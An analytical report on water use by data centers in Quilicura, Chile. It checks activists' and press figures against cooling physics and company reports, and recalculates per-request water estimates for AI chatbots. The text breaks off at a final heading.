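Google's center cools its servers with two water circuits, one closed and one open, according to Pitavy. In a typical system of this kind, fans blow hot air from the servers across coils filled with water from the closed circuit. The warmed water flows through a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the open circuit without mixing with it. Pumps then send the open circuit's water to cooling towers, which spread it over a large surface while fans pull outside air through. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest cools and returns to the heat exchanger. The vapor rises from stacks along the building, forming the plume that visitors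 to Quilicura often describe.

Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat. Warming the same liter by 10°C absorbs only about 0.012 kWh, so evaporation is nearly 60 times as effective. When 1% of the water in a tower evaporates, the other 99% cools by almost 6°C. The water needed to remove a given amount of heat is therefore roughly

liters evaporated = heat in kWh ÷ 0.68

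Computers that draw one megawatt all day produce 24,000 kWh of heat, and removing it by evaporation takes about 35,000 liters of water. The actual amount varies with the weather, because on a cold day the air absorbs some of the heat directly and less water evaporates.

Cooling towers also use water that does not evaporate. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in the remaining water, and these would build up and coat the pipes with scale, so operators drain some of the water and add fresh water. The drained water is most of what companies report as discharge, which EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, defines as water that goes to a wastewater plant or back to the environment.

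### Water usage effectiveness

Operators compare sites by water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = liters of water used on site ÷ kWh of electricity used by the computers

A lower WUE is better. Companies can calculate it from either water consumption or withdrawal, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper on the twenty largest operators. Google withdraws almost twice as much water as it consumes in Quilicura, so its WUE there would be almost twice as high if calculated from withdrawal.

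If evaporation removes all the heat, WUE based on consumption is about 1.5 liters per kWh, or slightly more counting the heat from pumps, fans and electrical losses. A site that uses no evaporation can score close to zero. But WUE leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the data center's electricity. Andrés Díaz, the engineering professor at Diego Portales University, makes this point in GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, a September 2026 article from the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio. WUE also counts a liter in a rainy country the same as a liter in the Maipo basin.

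### Cooling without a tower

In direct evaporation, fans pull outside air through wet material before it reaches the servers. The water cools the air and makes it more humid, and the air then carries the servers' heat out of the building. Operators can leave the system dry for most of the year and switch on the water only when it is hot. This method suits Santiago's summers because water evaporates readily into hot, dry air, but summer is also when the region gets the least rain.

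Such systems use little water over a year, but they need it all at once. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on American data centers, argues that the limit on their water use is often how much a public water system can deliver on the hottest days. If the system can't deliver enough, operators may have to use dry cooling, which needs more electricity just when the power grid is under summer strain.

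A closed loop with chillers works more like a refrigerator. Water circulates past the servers, a compressor pumps the heat out of it, and fans blow the heat into the outside air. The operator fills the loop once and tops up small losses. In the south of Santiago, Odata fills 32 such systems with 240,000 liters in total and expects to lose 50 liters a year, according to Vallejos Calderón. Some operators circulate a refrigerant instead of water. Cirion, which has been building in Quilicura, cools its Chilean data centers this way. Its manager Pablo García told El Mercurio that they use less water than a house, and only to keep the air humid enough to prevent static electricity.

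The phrase "closed loop" can mislead, however, because the amount of water a data center needs depends on how the heat finally leaves the building. Google's center also has a closed circuit, but its heat ends up in a tower that evaporates water.

When the weather is cool enough, a data center can also use outside air with little further treatment. EdgeConneX does this in Colina, north of Quilicura, and cools the air with refrigerant. Google has chosen air cooling for its planned center in Cerrillos (Parra, 2026, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*).

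Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. Díaz told El Mercurio that systems that do this have to use more energy and are more expensive to run. Google says that cooling with water can cut a data center's energy use by about 10% compared with air. The difference depends on the climate. According to Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025), its Dublin center consumed 0.1 million gallons of water in 2024, about a thousandth of what Quilicura did. Yet Dublin used electricity slightly more efficiently, with a power usage effectiveness, or PUE (all the electricity a site uses divided by what its computers use), of 1.08, against 1.09 in Quilicura. Ireland's air is presumably cool enough to do the cooling that evaporating water does in Santiago.

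### Google's right and Google's use

Google has the right to pump up to 50 liters per second from the Maipo aquifer. Pitavy writes that the company pays nothing for this water and that the center "officially" consumes the full 50 liters per second. That figure is the most Google may pump, and the company publishes how much it actually uses.

In 2024, the Quilicura center withdrew 219.0 million gallons, discharged 97.2 million and consumed the remaining 121.8 million, according to Google. In metric units:

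| Google in Quilicura | Million liters a year | Million liters a day | Liters per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full water right | 1,577 | 4.3 | 50 |
| Withdrawal, 2024 | 829 | 2.3 | 26 |
| Consumption, 2024 | 461 | 1.3 | 15 |

So Google withdrew just over half of the water its right allows and consumed a bit less than a third. These figures are averages, and the cooling towers evaporate more water in summer. On the hottest afternoons, withdrawals may come much closer to 50 liters per second, but annual totals don't show whether they do.

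According to BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023* (2024), the center consumed 104 million gallons in 2022 and 105 million in 2023, so consumption rose 16% in 2024. The PUE stayed at 1.09 throughout, which suggests that the center was doing more computing, though hotter weather could also explain part of the rise. The web page for Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) gives global results for 2025 but none for Quilicura. El Mercurio's article of September 2026 still uses the 2024 figure, taken from a publication by a Google manager earlier that year.

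Google's Quilicura data center discharges about 44% of the water it takes in, compared with 21% across all of the company's data centers. If most of the discharge is water drained from the cooling towers, minerals in the Quilicura towers reach only a little more than twice their original concentration before the operators replace the water, compared with almost five times for the company as a whole. Mineral-rich groundwater would be a natural explanation, but Google doesn't give a reason in its tables.

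The effect on Quilicura's water supply depends on where the discharge goes. Water that returns to the ground nearby is still available to local wells. Water that enters a sewer goes to a treatment plant and may rejoin the river far downstream, which returns it to the Maipo basin but not to Quilicura's aquifer. If Google uses the sewer, the 829 million liters it withdraws measure the local effect better than the 461 million it consumes.

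It is also unclear how much of the water comes from Google's own well. Pitavy says the company pumps it on site. Google divides its total withdrawal into drinking water, other fresh water and treated wastewater. Other sites account for all of the last two categories, so Quilicura's water must count as drinking water, which could be clean groundwater or water bought from the public utility. If some of it came from the utility, Google pumped less than 26 liters per second from its well.

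Ernst & Young gave limited assurance, a weaker check than a full audit, for Google's worldwide water totals, but its schedule does not list individual sites. Google's electricity use offers a partial check on the Quilicura figure. All of the company's operations in Latin America, including offices, used 500,400 megawatt-hours in 2024, or 57 megawatts (MW) on average. If all of that electricity had turned into heat in Quilicura, and evaporation had removed all of the heat, the cooling towers would have consumed about 736 million liters of water. The reported 461 million liters is well below this limit and would be enough to remove about 36 MW of heat.

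The same figures put rough bounds on the center's WUE. Based on water consumption, it must be at least 1.0 liter per kWh, because the center's computers cannot have used more electricity than Google used in all of Latin America. It should be at most about 1.6, the value if evaporation removes all the heat. Evaporation therefore provides most, and perhaps all, of the center's cooling.

### Sonda and the golf course

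Sonda's cooling system uses 640,813 liters of water a day, which the company reuses to water the Aconcagua golf club, according to Vallejos Calderón. That is about 234 million liters a year. He contrasts the green course with nearby homes on Caupolicán Street, where families rely on water trucks and cannot afford to play at the club.

Because the water is reused, it is hard to say how much the data center consumes. If all 640,813 liters evaporated in a cooling tower, they would remove about 18 MW of heat and leave no water for the golf course. If the water only passed through the building and warmed up by 10°C, it would remove about 0.3 MW, and nearly all of it would reach the golf course. Actual consumption could be anywhere between these two cases, depending on whether the 640,813 liters enter the system or leave it.

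Grass also loses most of its water to the air, so the basin gets little back either way. Sonda's cooling adds little to the total if the club would otherwise have pumped its own water. But if the club waters its lawns only because this water is available, the data center and the golf course together consume 234 million liters that would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

Google also defends its water use by comparing each site's consumption with that of golf courses, and it puts its Quilicura site at less than one course. Google counts a course as using roughly 150 million gallons (570 million liters) a year. That is more than twice what Sonda supplies to the golf course in Quilicura, although the club may have other sources. Google's site consumes about twice as much water as Sonda supplies to the club.

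### Ascenty's closed loops

Ascenty's first two buildings cool their servers with chillers and recirculated water. Together they need about 600,000 liters a year, or about 1,640 liters a day. Google's center withdraws that daily amount in about a minute.

Ascenty's campus, including its third building, can supply 42 MW of computing power. If the company used cooling towers and ran that load at full capacity all year, it would evaporate about 540 million liters of water, more than Google does now. Its closed-loop chillers avoid almost all of this evaporation but use extra electricity.

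The planned "Data Hall Quilicura" follows the same approach on a new site. The plans include 21 chillers, two 20-cubic-meter tanks for drinking water and two more of the same size for fighting fires, according to SEA's *Informe Consolidado de la Evaluación*. Google's average withdrawal would empty both drinking-water tanks in about 25 minutes. The tanks' size doesn't show how much water the center would use in a year, since the company can refill them, but they would be very small for a center that relied on evaporation.

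### What Microsoft planned and what it built

According to Vallejos Calderón, when Microsoft announced its Chilean investment, it promoted a design in which servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid boils off the hot chips, condenses and flows back, so the system needs no water. A year later the company filed plans for a Quilicura data center cooled by direct evaporation. The system would use water only when the outside air was hotter than 29.44°C, which Microsoft expected on about 25 days a year. Vallejos Calderón considers the change a broken promise.

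He gives the water requirement as more than 610,000 liters, per year on one page of his article and per day on another. The yearly figure is based on the assumption that the company fills the system only once, which he notes is unclear from the filing. If Microsoft needed 610,000 liters on each of the 25 hot days, the total would be 15.25 million liters a year.

The figure of 610,000 liters seems more likely to be daily than yearly. A yearly total of that size, spread over 25 days, would come to 24,400 liters a day. Evaporating that much over ten hot hours would remove less than 2 MW of heat, which is very little for a large data center. The yearly reading is still possible, because in this design the outside air carries off most of the heat and the water only has to cool that air by a few degrees.

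Microsoft seems never to have used this design. GDA reports that the company replaced the Quilicura project with three sites in the Santiago region and now says it "does not use water for its cooling system". These are very probably the sites of the cloud region that opened in June 2025. Neither account names them, so one could still be in Quilicura, but the company's statement covers all three. If the statement is accurate, Microsoft uses no water for cooling in Quilicura.

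The change fits a wider pattern in Chile. Natalia López, head of the industry association Chile Data Centers, says that no data center installed in the country in the last five years consumes water "permanently", though that description would also fit a system that evaporates water on 25 days a year. Antonia Berríos of the environmental organization FIMA also finds that fewer and fewer of the projects under assessment use water for cooling, but she adds that not all projects go through assessment.

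### Correcting the total for Quilicura

Vallejos Calderón adds up the water use of the four companies in Quilicura and arrives at 1,578,650,813 liters a year. The last digits make it possible to reconstruct his sum:

1,576,800,000 + 640,813 + 600,000 + 610,000 = 1,578,650,813

The first number is 50 liters per second for a full year, so he counted all the water Google has the right to take as water it used. The second is Sonda's water use for one day. The others are Ascenty's yearly amount and Microsoft's 610,000 liters, counted once.

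Correcting the total to count Sonda's water use over a full year and Microsoft's over 25 days raises it to about 1.83 billion liters. Using Google's measured withdrawal instead of its water right, and what Microsoft says it built instead of what it planned, lowers the total to about 1.06 billion.

| Million liters a year | Vallejos Calderón's sum | With daily figures corrected | With Google's 2024 withdrawal and Microsoft's dry cooling |
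|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,576.8 | 1,576.8 | 829.0 |
| Sonda | 0.6 | 233.9 | 233.9 |
| Ascenty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 0.6 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,578.7 | 1,826.5 | 1,063.5 |

The last column gives the best available estimate of withdrawal, which is about a third less than the published total. Consumption is lower still. Google and Ascenty together consume about 462 million liters, and Sonda consumes between zero and 234 million, depending on how one counts the golf course.

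The Sonda and Ascenty figures are what the companies told the authorities before or during approval, and nobody has published meter readings for either. Sonda may also have changed its system since 2012. The sum omits Ascenty's third building and Cirion, although their type of cooling suggests they would add little.

His total for the whole Santiago region, about 1.6 billion liters, has similar problems. For Odata, he counts the water that fills the loops as if the company used it every year. For Amazon's two planned centers, he enters 5,775,000 liters each, though he writes that the company expected to need at most 3% of that. These errors barely change the total, because Google's water right makes up almost 99% of it. Vallejos Calderón, a law student, pieced the numbers together from approval documents because no authority had published a comparable list. He notes under his table that the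 companies' filings are neither clear nor uniform and that a precise calculation is impossible.

### Is real use five to ten times higher?

Local associations estimate that Google's center really consumes 5 to 10 times its 50 liters per second, according to Pitavy, who does not explain how they reached this figure. Because the claim is about hidden use, it can be refuted using the physics of evaporation but not Google's own water figures.

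Evaporating 50 liters per second removes

50 liters × 3,600 seconds × 0.68 kWh = 122,400 kWh per hour, or about 122 MW

To evaporate five times as much, the center would have to produce about 610 MW of heat, and for ten times as much, about 1,220 MW. Chile's data centers had a combined capacity of 166 MW, according to InvestChile, and Google reported average power use of 57 MW for all of Latin America. Even if a company hid a well, it could hardly hide the power lines for a load at least ten times Google's average for the region.

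The associations may have meant withdrawal rather than consumption. Withdrawal includes water that the data center drains away without evaporating, so the heat the center produces doesn't limit it. But at 250 liters per second, the low end of the estimate, the center would have to discharge more than 90% of the water, well over 200 liters every second, into a sewer or canal in a municipality where activists have photographed and catalogued the waterways for years. Google would also have to pay to pump and treat water it had no use for.

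The estimate is therefore almost certainly wrong. Even the full water right is more than the data center could have evaporated in 2024, since 57 MW of heat can evaporate only about 23 liters per second.

### One to three million liters a day

The campaign's press material said that a large data center uses 1 to 3 million liters of water a day. Google's center is within this range whether use is measured as water consumed (1.3 million liters) or withdrawn (2.3 million). By the evaporation formula, evaporating 1 to 3 million liters a day removes 28 to 85 MW of heat, a reasonable range for a large center with cooling towers.

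But the figure doesn't apply to Quilicura's other data centers. Sonda uses less than 1 million liters a day, Ascenty's two buildings use less than 2,000, and Microsoft says it uses none for cooling. El Cronista's "can require" is accurate because it referred to traditional cooling. SiliconANGLE's "typically consumes" is wrong for Quilicura and for most data centers built recently in Chile. The journal article *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* (2025) also overgeneralizes when it calls data centers true "sinks" of energy and water. That description fits Google's center, but Ascenty's buildings are a sink only for energy.

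### Compared with households and farms

Vallejos Calderón writes that the 169 liters per second Google once sought in Cerrillos would amount, in 24 hours, to what the municipality's more than 80,000 residents use at home in a year. This is wrong by a factor of 365. In 24 hours, 169 liters per second comes to 14.6 million liters, or about 180 liters per resident, which is a normal amount for one day. That daily figure can be used to compare data centers' water use with that of households.

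At that rate, Google's withdrawal in Quilicura equals the household use of about 12,400 people. That is 4.5% of the municipality's 275,000 residents and less than 0.2% of the Santiago region's population of more than 7 million. Comparing withdrawals is fair because homes also return most of their water through the drains.

Other comparisons are less careful. Myle, in *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry*, equates the 461 million liters that Google consumed with the annual use of 8,500 households. That would give each household less than 150 liters a day, which is not enough for one person at the rate above. At that rate, the water would supply about 2,300 three-person households.

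Farms in the Maipo basin consume perhaps 2,000 times as much water as Google's data center. In a climate like Santiago's, a hectare of irrigated orchard loses very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 cubic meters of water a year to the air, so Google's 461,000 cubic meters would supply about 50 hectares. The basin has on the order of 100,000 hectares of irrigated land.

Industrial users are harder to compare. Google shares the industrial zone with many factories, and Pitavy found it difficult to depict every building that draws on the groundwater there. He ended up painting only Google's, partly against his wishes. It is unclear whether Google uses the most water among them or is just the best known.

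### The wetland

Harm to Quilicura's wetland should be judged at a smaller scale than the basin, because the wetland covers only 468 hectares, less than 5 square kilometers. The municipality lies in a hollow that once held a lake, and the groundwater is close to the surface. Water drains toward the wetland from three hills, Cerro Renca, Cerro Lo Ruiz and Cerro San Ignacio. Parts of the wetland are wet in winter and dry in summer even in good years, which is one reason people mistake it for wasteland. It also has frequent fires.

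Sources differ on when the wetland gained legal protection. Pitavy says that parts of it were protected in May 2025 and that the canal feeding them was left out. But in January 2025, the municipality wrote in its comments on Ascenty's Data Hall project that the San Ignacio canal beside the site was already part of an urban wetland declaration, according to SEA. There may have been more than one declaration, or the municipality may have meant an application that the ministry had not yet decided. Pitavy and the municipality may also mean different channels, since Pitavy says elsewhere that the Las Cruces stream feeds the wetland.

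The San Ignacio canal will carry rainwater away from Ascenty's new data center, so the municipality asked the company to help maintain the canal. A data center that uses hardly any water for cooling can still affect a wetland, because rain that might have soaked into the ground runs off its roofs and pavement into a channel.

In 2024, Google's data center consumed about as much water as the wetland loses in rainfall when a drought cuts a year's rain by 30%. The center pumped 829 million liters that year and consumed 461 million. Spread over the wetland's 468 hectares, the water pumped would be about 18 centimeters deep, and the water consumed about 10 centimeters. Santiago normally gets around 30 centimeters of rain a year, so a 30% cut is 9 centimeters.

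This comparison makes the pumping look worse than it probably is. A well draws on an aquifer much larger than the wetland, and rain and rivers refill that aquifer from a wide area. The drought also reduces the supply across that whole area. The effect on the wetland depends on how deep Google pumps and whether clay layers separate that depth from the shallow groundwater that keeps the reeds wet. Vallejos Calderón has said the aquifers connect. If they do, the data center could be doing real damage locally while barely affecting the basin.

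The wetland's drying may have several other causes. The drought began in 2010, factories also pump groundwater, and new neighborhoods and industrial yards have covered soil that used to absorb rain. Pitavy treats this urban growth and industry's extraction of water as main causes. Vallejos Calderón says the wetland had been drying for about a decade, which matches the opening of Google's data center in 2015 but also fits the other causes.

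Well records could distinguish the effect of Google's pumping from that of the drought. If Google's pumping is to blame, water levels should have fallen most near its well, and they should drop further in hot weeks, when the cooling towers evaporate more water. If the drought is the main cause, levels should have fallen by similar amounts in places far from any data center. Checking this requires water levels from several wells and Google's daily or weekly withdrawals, but the company's environmental report gives only one number a year.

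## How much water one AI request uses

Tombras says Quili.AI saved 12,500 liters of water, which is half a liter for each of 25,000 requests. Noticias Ambientales reported that a single request to a conventional chatbot can consume 0.5 to 2 liters. Measured water use for text chats is far lower. Google reports about a quarter of a milliliter per request for cooling, and adding the water that power plants consume brings the total to roughly one milliliter. A six-second AI video may well use half a liter.

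### Where half a liter came from

The number probably comes from a study of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3 consumed a 500-milliliter bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 milliliters each. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* words it differently, as a bottle for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers. The Noticias Ambientales article also prints the GPT-3 estimate further down, although its figure of 0.5 to 2 liters is 10 to 200 times as high.

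The claim that a single request uses a bottle of water appeared in September 2024. The Washington Post worked with Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the GPT-3 study, and reported that the newer model GPT-4 used 519 milliliters to write one 100-word email (Crouse, 2024, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*). Other outlets repeated the figure, including Fortune in *How much water does AI use?* and the fact-checking site Snopes.

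The organizers have not published their calculation. They may have used the GPT-4 figure or misread "500 milliliters for 10 to 50 responses" as 500 milliliters for one. The upper end of the press range, two liters, may be a generous rounding of almost 1.5 liters. In the GPT-3 study, a response in Washington state took 2.8 times as much water as the American average, and 2.8 times 519 milliliters is almost 1.5 liters.

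The GPT-4 figure depends on assuming that one email takes 140 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, 35 times what the earlier study assumed for GPT-3. Ren never published a method for the 140 Wh estimate. The blogger Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, tried to reconstruct one from a podcast interview and a later paper. He thinks Ren started with about 5.1 Wh for an email written by Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and scaled that up to the size of GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many, which gives about 133 Wh.

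If Masley is right, the method overstated the energy for several reasons at once:

- GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters for any one word, which would make the estimate about 6 times too high.
- The Llama figure came from an inefficient hardware setup, and Ren's team scaled it up too steeply for longer answers (1.5 times).
- Microsoft researchers later wrote that such laboratory tests can overstate the energy of real services by 4 to 20 times.
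- The newspaper applied an estimate for 100 to 200 words to an email of 100 (another 1.5 times).

Multiplied together, these errors make the estimate 54 to 270 times too high and leave 0.5 to 2.6 Wh per email. Masley admits that the errors may overlap, and the reconstruction is still a guess. He also offers a simpler check that doesn't depend on it. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so an email that used 140 Wh would have occupied the whole machine for 50 seconds. In practice, such a server handles many requests at once and answers each in a few seconds.

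hauntsaninja (2025), in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, a blogger who has worked at OpenAI since 2020, compared the figure with prices and concluded that it was perhaps 1,000 times too high. OpenAI charged at most $10 for a million tokens (pieces of words) from its model GPT-4o, so a 100-word email cost about a tenth of a cent. Even at a cheap 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh would have cost OpenAI 0.7 cents. GPT-4o was a newer and cheaper model than the original GPT-4, so this check says more about chatbots in 2025 than about the email in the newspaper.

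The figure also gives an implausibly high total when applied to all ChatGPT requests. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion requests a day by July 2025, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). At 140 Wh each, those requests would use 128 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity that all the world's data centers used in 2025.

Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that Ren, the researcher behind the statistic, no longer agrees with it. Ren now estimates that an average chatbot request uses about 15 milliliters of water, a third of it in the data center. That is still well above the companies' figures, but only 3% of what the campaign assumed.

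### The formula

Li and colleagues count two kinds of water for each request. One is the water that evaporates at the data center to cool the computers. The other is the water that power plants consume to generate the electricity, including the electricity for fans, pumps and other overhead:

water per request = E × WUE + E × PUE × W

E is the electricity the computers use for the request, in kilowatt-hours. WUE (cooling water) and PUE (building overhead) are the measures used earlier for Google's data centers. W is the number of liters of water consumed to generate one kilowatt-hour.

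For GPT-3, Li and colleagues took E as 0.004 kWh. They did not measure it. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had said that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kWh, and they assumed the same per page for a request with up to about 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. With averages for Microsoft's American data centers, the formula gives

- on site: 0.004 × 0.55 = 0.0022 liters, or 2.2 milliliters
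- power plants: 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.142 = 0.0147 liters, or 14.7 milliliters

The total is 16.9 milliliters per response, so a bottle lasts for about 30 responses. The data center evaporates 13% of that water on site. The newspaper's figure for an email is consistent with the same averages. Multiplying 140 Wh by the sum of 0.55 and 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour, without any overhead, gives 517 milliliters.

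Li and colleagues' estimates vary widely by location, from 7.1 milliliters in Ireland to 47.5 in Washington state. Washington's figure is high because of hydropower. Water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams, and the researchers count that evaporation as consumption. Masley objects that a reservoir would lose the same amount whether or not a data center bought the electricity. He calculates that Washington's figure falls to about 5.5 milliliters if reservoir evaporation is excluded, and adds that reservoirs account for about half of the power-plant water in the American average.

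The same formula works with current values. Google's median text request uses 0.22 Wh in the computers and 0.02 Wh in overhead. Google's data centers consume 1.15 liters of water per kWh on site, and American power plants consume an average of 3.14 liters per kWh.

- on site: 0.22 Wh × 1.15 = 0.25 milliliters
- power plants: 0.24 Wh × 3.14 = 0.75 milliliters

The total is one milliliter, or about 20 drops.

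Researchers disagree about how much water power plants use per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Li and colleagues used 3.14 liters but noted that Meta had reported 3.7 for its own data centers and that a recent US government laboratory report gave 4.35. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) uses 1.29 liters and sets on-site water use to zero for a closed-loop data center. With those two values and the paper's overhead factor of 1.2, the same request would use about a third of a milliliter, all of it at power plants. None of these figures is specific to Chile's grid.

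### Google's measurement

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used meters where most earlier researchers had used assumptions. They recorded the power going into the machines that served Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and divided it by the number of requests. In May 2025 the median text request took 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory that support them, 0.02 for machines kept idle in case of a surge, and 0.02 for overhead. They left out training, the network and users' own devices. Multiplying the computers' share by Google's average WUE gave 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. (The 0.25 in the worked example differs only because of rounding.)

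Estimates of the energy used by one request depend on what researchers count. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centers, they got 0.10 Wh. They also cite two earlier tests of the same Llama model whose results differed by a factor of six because the testers had counted different things.

Energy per median request fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly through more efficient models. That implies about 8 Wh per request in May 2024, twice what Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3. Google's WUE was the same in both years, so a median request in 2024 would have consumed about 8.6 milliliters on site, or around 33 with power plants included. The larger figure is within the GPT-3 estimate of 10 to 50 milliliters. That estimate may therefore have been quite reasonable for its time, and people who repeat it now are wrong mostly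 because it is old. In September 2026, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* still gave 500 milliliters for 10 to 50 "AI responses", without mentioning that the number was for GPT-3.

### OpenAI's and Mistral's figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT request used about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 milliliters) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number but found plenty missing from it. Altman's figures imply 0.95 liters of water per kWh, which probably covers only cooling, since power plants at the American average would have added another milliliter per request.

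The French company Mistral AI reports in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* that a 400-token response from its assistant, roughly 300 words, takes 45 milliliters of water, much more than Google's 0.26. Carbone 4, the consulting firm that worked on the study, says Mistral's figure covers the whole life cycle, from making the hardware to training and answering requests. Google's figure covers only cooling, so the difference in efficiency between the two companies' models could be much smaller than the difference between the figures. Elsworth and colleagues nevertheless cite Mistral's 45 milliliters, and 50 from the GPT-3 study, when they call their own result "orders of magnitude" lower than previous estimates.

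A fairer comparison would use the on-site part of the GPT-3 estimate, 2.2 milliliters. Google's number is lower by a factor of eight or nine, a big improvement but only about one order of magnitude.

### How far the critics could move Google's number

Ren told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. His main complaint was that Google left out the water used by power plants. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Google called the work of Ren's university "flawed" and defended its own aim of a clear and repeatable method. Mukherjee (2026) raised Ren's objection again in November 2026, in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

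The objection is correct. By the formula, including power-plant water would raise Google's figure two- to fivefold, from 0.26 milliliters to between 0.6 and 1.3, depending on whether one uses 1.29 or 4.35 liters per kWh. That is still far below the 50 milliliters that ITdaily's account implies. The 50-milliliter figure was the top of the range for GPT-3, a different model that needed far more electricity per response.

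For Quilicura, though, on-site water is the better measure, because the campaign was about wells and a wetland next to data centers, and the power plants on Chile's grid may be in other river basins. With a WUE between 1.0 and 1.6, Google's Quilicura center would consume 0.22 to 0.35 milliliters to answer the median request, which is close to Google's average.

Critics also object to Google's use of the median, the middle value when all requests are ranked. Google ranked its models by average energy per request, found the model that served the middle request, and reported that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a few very demanding requests would raise the mean, or ordinary average. The median makes sense for describing a typical user, but calculating the water used by 25,000 requests requires the mean, because the demanding requests use water too.

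Google has not published the mean. If 5% of requests took 50 times as much energy as the median and the rest took the median amount, the mean would be about 3.5 times the median, and an average request would consume about 3.5 milliliters with power plants included. The mean would have to be about 500 times the median to reach the campaign's half liter. Ren also criticized Google for not saying how long its median request was, so nobody can compare it properly with a 100-word email or a 400-token response.

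### Pictures, videos and long answers

Google measured only text requests, and a picture probably takes more energy. If it takes ten times as much as the median text request, it consumes about 10 milliliters of water, counting cooling and power plants. For video, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 115 Wh for a six-second clip. With Google's cooling and American power plants, that comes to 0.53 liters of water, so the campaign's figure is about right for a short video. In a closed-loop data center with the lower power-plant factor, the same clip would consume under 0.2 liters.

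Generating more text also uses more water. The same paper assumes 1,500 joules for a typical answer of 500 tokens, or 3 joules per token. At that rate, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it replies would use 8.3 Wh and consume nearly 40 milliliters of water, though the user might see only a paragraph of the text.

Water per request is a nearly meaningless measure for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) estimates 0.09 to 0.15 milliliters per document, but its agent calls the model only once per document, and the energy use of 0.50 Wh is assumed. The paper also uses a WUE of 0.18 to 0.30 liters per kWh, and Google's published 1.15 would raise the result to about 0.6 milliliters. If an agent called a model 200 times to finish one job, and each call used as much water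 as Google's median request, the job would consume about 50 milliliters on site. Agents' calls are often longer than a chat message.

### The United Nations figure

The United Nations University's water institute published another high estimate in 2026, about 29 milliliters per text request, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. Other figures from the same report imply a much lower number. Changing Times, in *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI*, gives the energy use as 0.42 Wh per text request. According to Travel Tomorrow, the report also says that data centers used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and that generating it took about 4.5 trillion liters of water, or 10 liters per kWh. At that rate, generating 0.42 Wh takes 4.2 milliliters.

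A second check gives a water footprint of 4 milliliters per request. Changing Times reports that a year of these requests has a water footprint equal to the minimum household needs of 500,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Physics World's *AI data centres electricity use nears country scale levels finds report* reports 2.5 billion requests a day. The calculation assumes about 20 liters per person per day, which the institute's own comparisons imply.

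The 29 milliliters may be for a different kind of request, a web search with an AI-generated answer. At 10 liters per kWh, it corresponds to 2.9 Wh, close to the institute's upper limit of 3 Wh for such a search. Ten liters per kWh is also two to three times the figures in the American studies, perhaps because of how the institute counts reservoirs.

### The day's saving, recalculated

All of these estimates can replace the half liter in Tombras's calculation.

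| Estimate | What it covers | Milliliters per request | Liters for 25,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median text request, 2025 | Cooling | 0.26 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI, average request, 2025 | Not stated, probably cooling | 0.32 | 8 |
| Google's figure with American power plants | Cooling and electricity | 1.0 | 25 |
| UN University, from its energy figure, 2026 | Electricity | 4.2 | 105 |
| Ren's current estimate | Cooling and electricity | 15 | 375 |
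| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | Cooling and electricity | 10–50 | 250–1,250 |
| Mistral, 400-token response, 2025 | Whole life cycle | 45 | 1,125 |
| Campaign | Not stated | 500 | 12,500 |

The best estimate for a day of text chats in 2026 is between 25 and a few hundred liters. Including pictures would not change that range much. If one request in ten had been for a picture, at 10 milliliters each, the low end would rise from 25 liters to 48. The campaign's figure of 12,500 liters is at least ten times as high as every other estimate in the table, and 500 times as high as Google's estimate with the water used by power plants added.

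Even 12,500 liters is only about 14 minutes of water consumption for Google's data center in Quilicura, which consumes 6.5 liters in less than half a second. If each text request used 0.26 milliliters, the center's daily consumption would be enough for almost 5 billion requests, about twice as many as ChatGPT received each day worldwide in mid-2025. Chats like those at Quili.AI are therefore unlikely to explain most of the water Google uses in Quilicura. Search, video, storage and AI tasks that need more computing probably account for far more.

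### "Not a drop"

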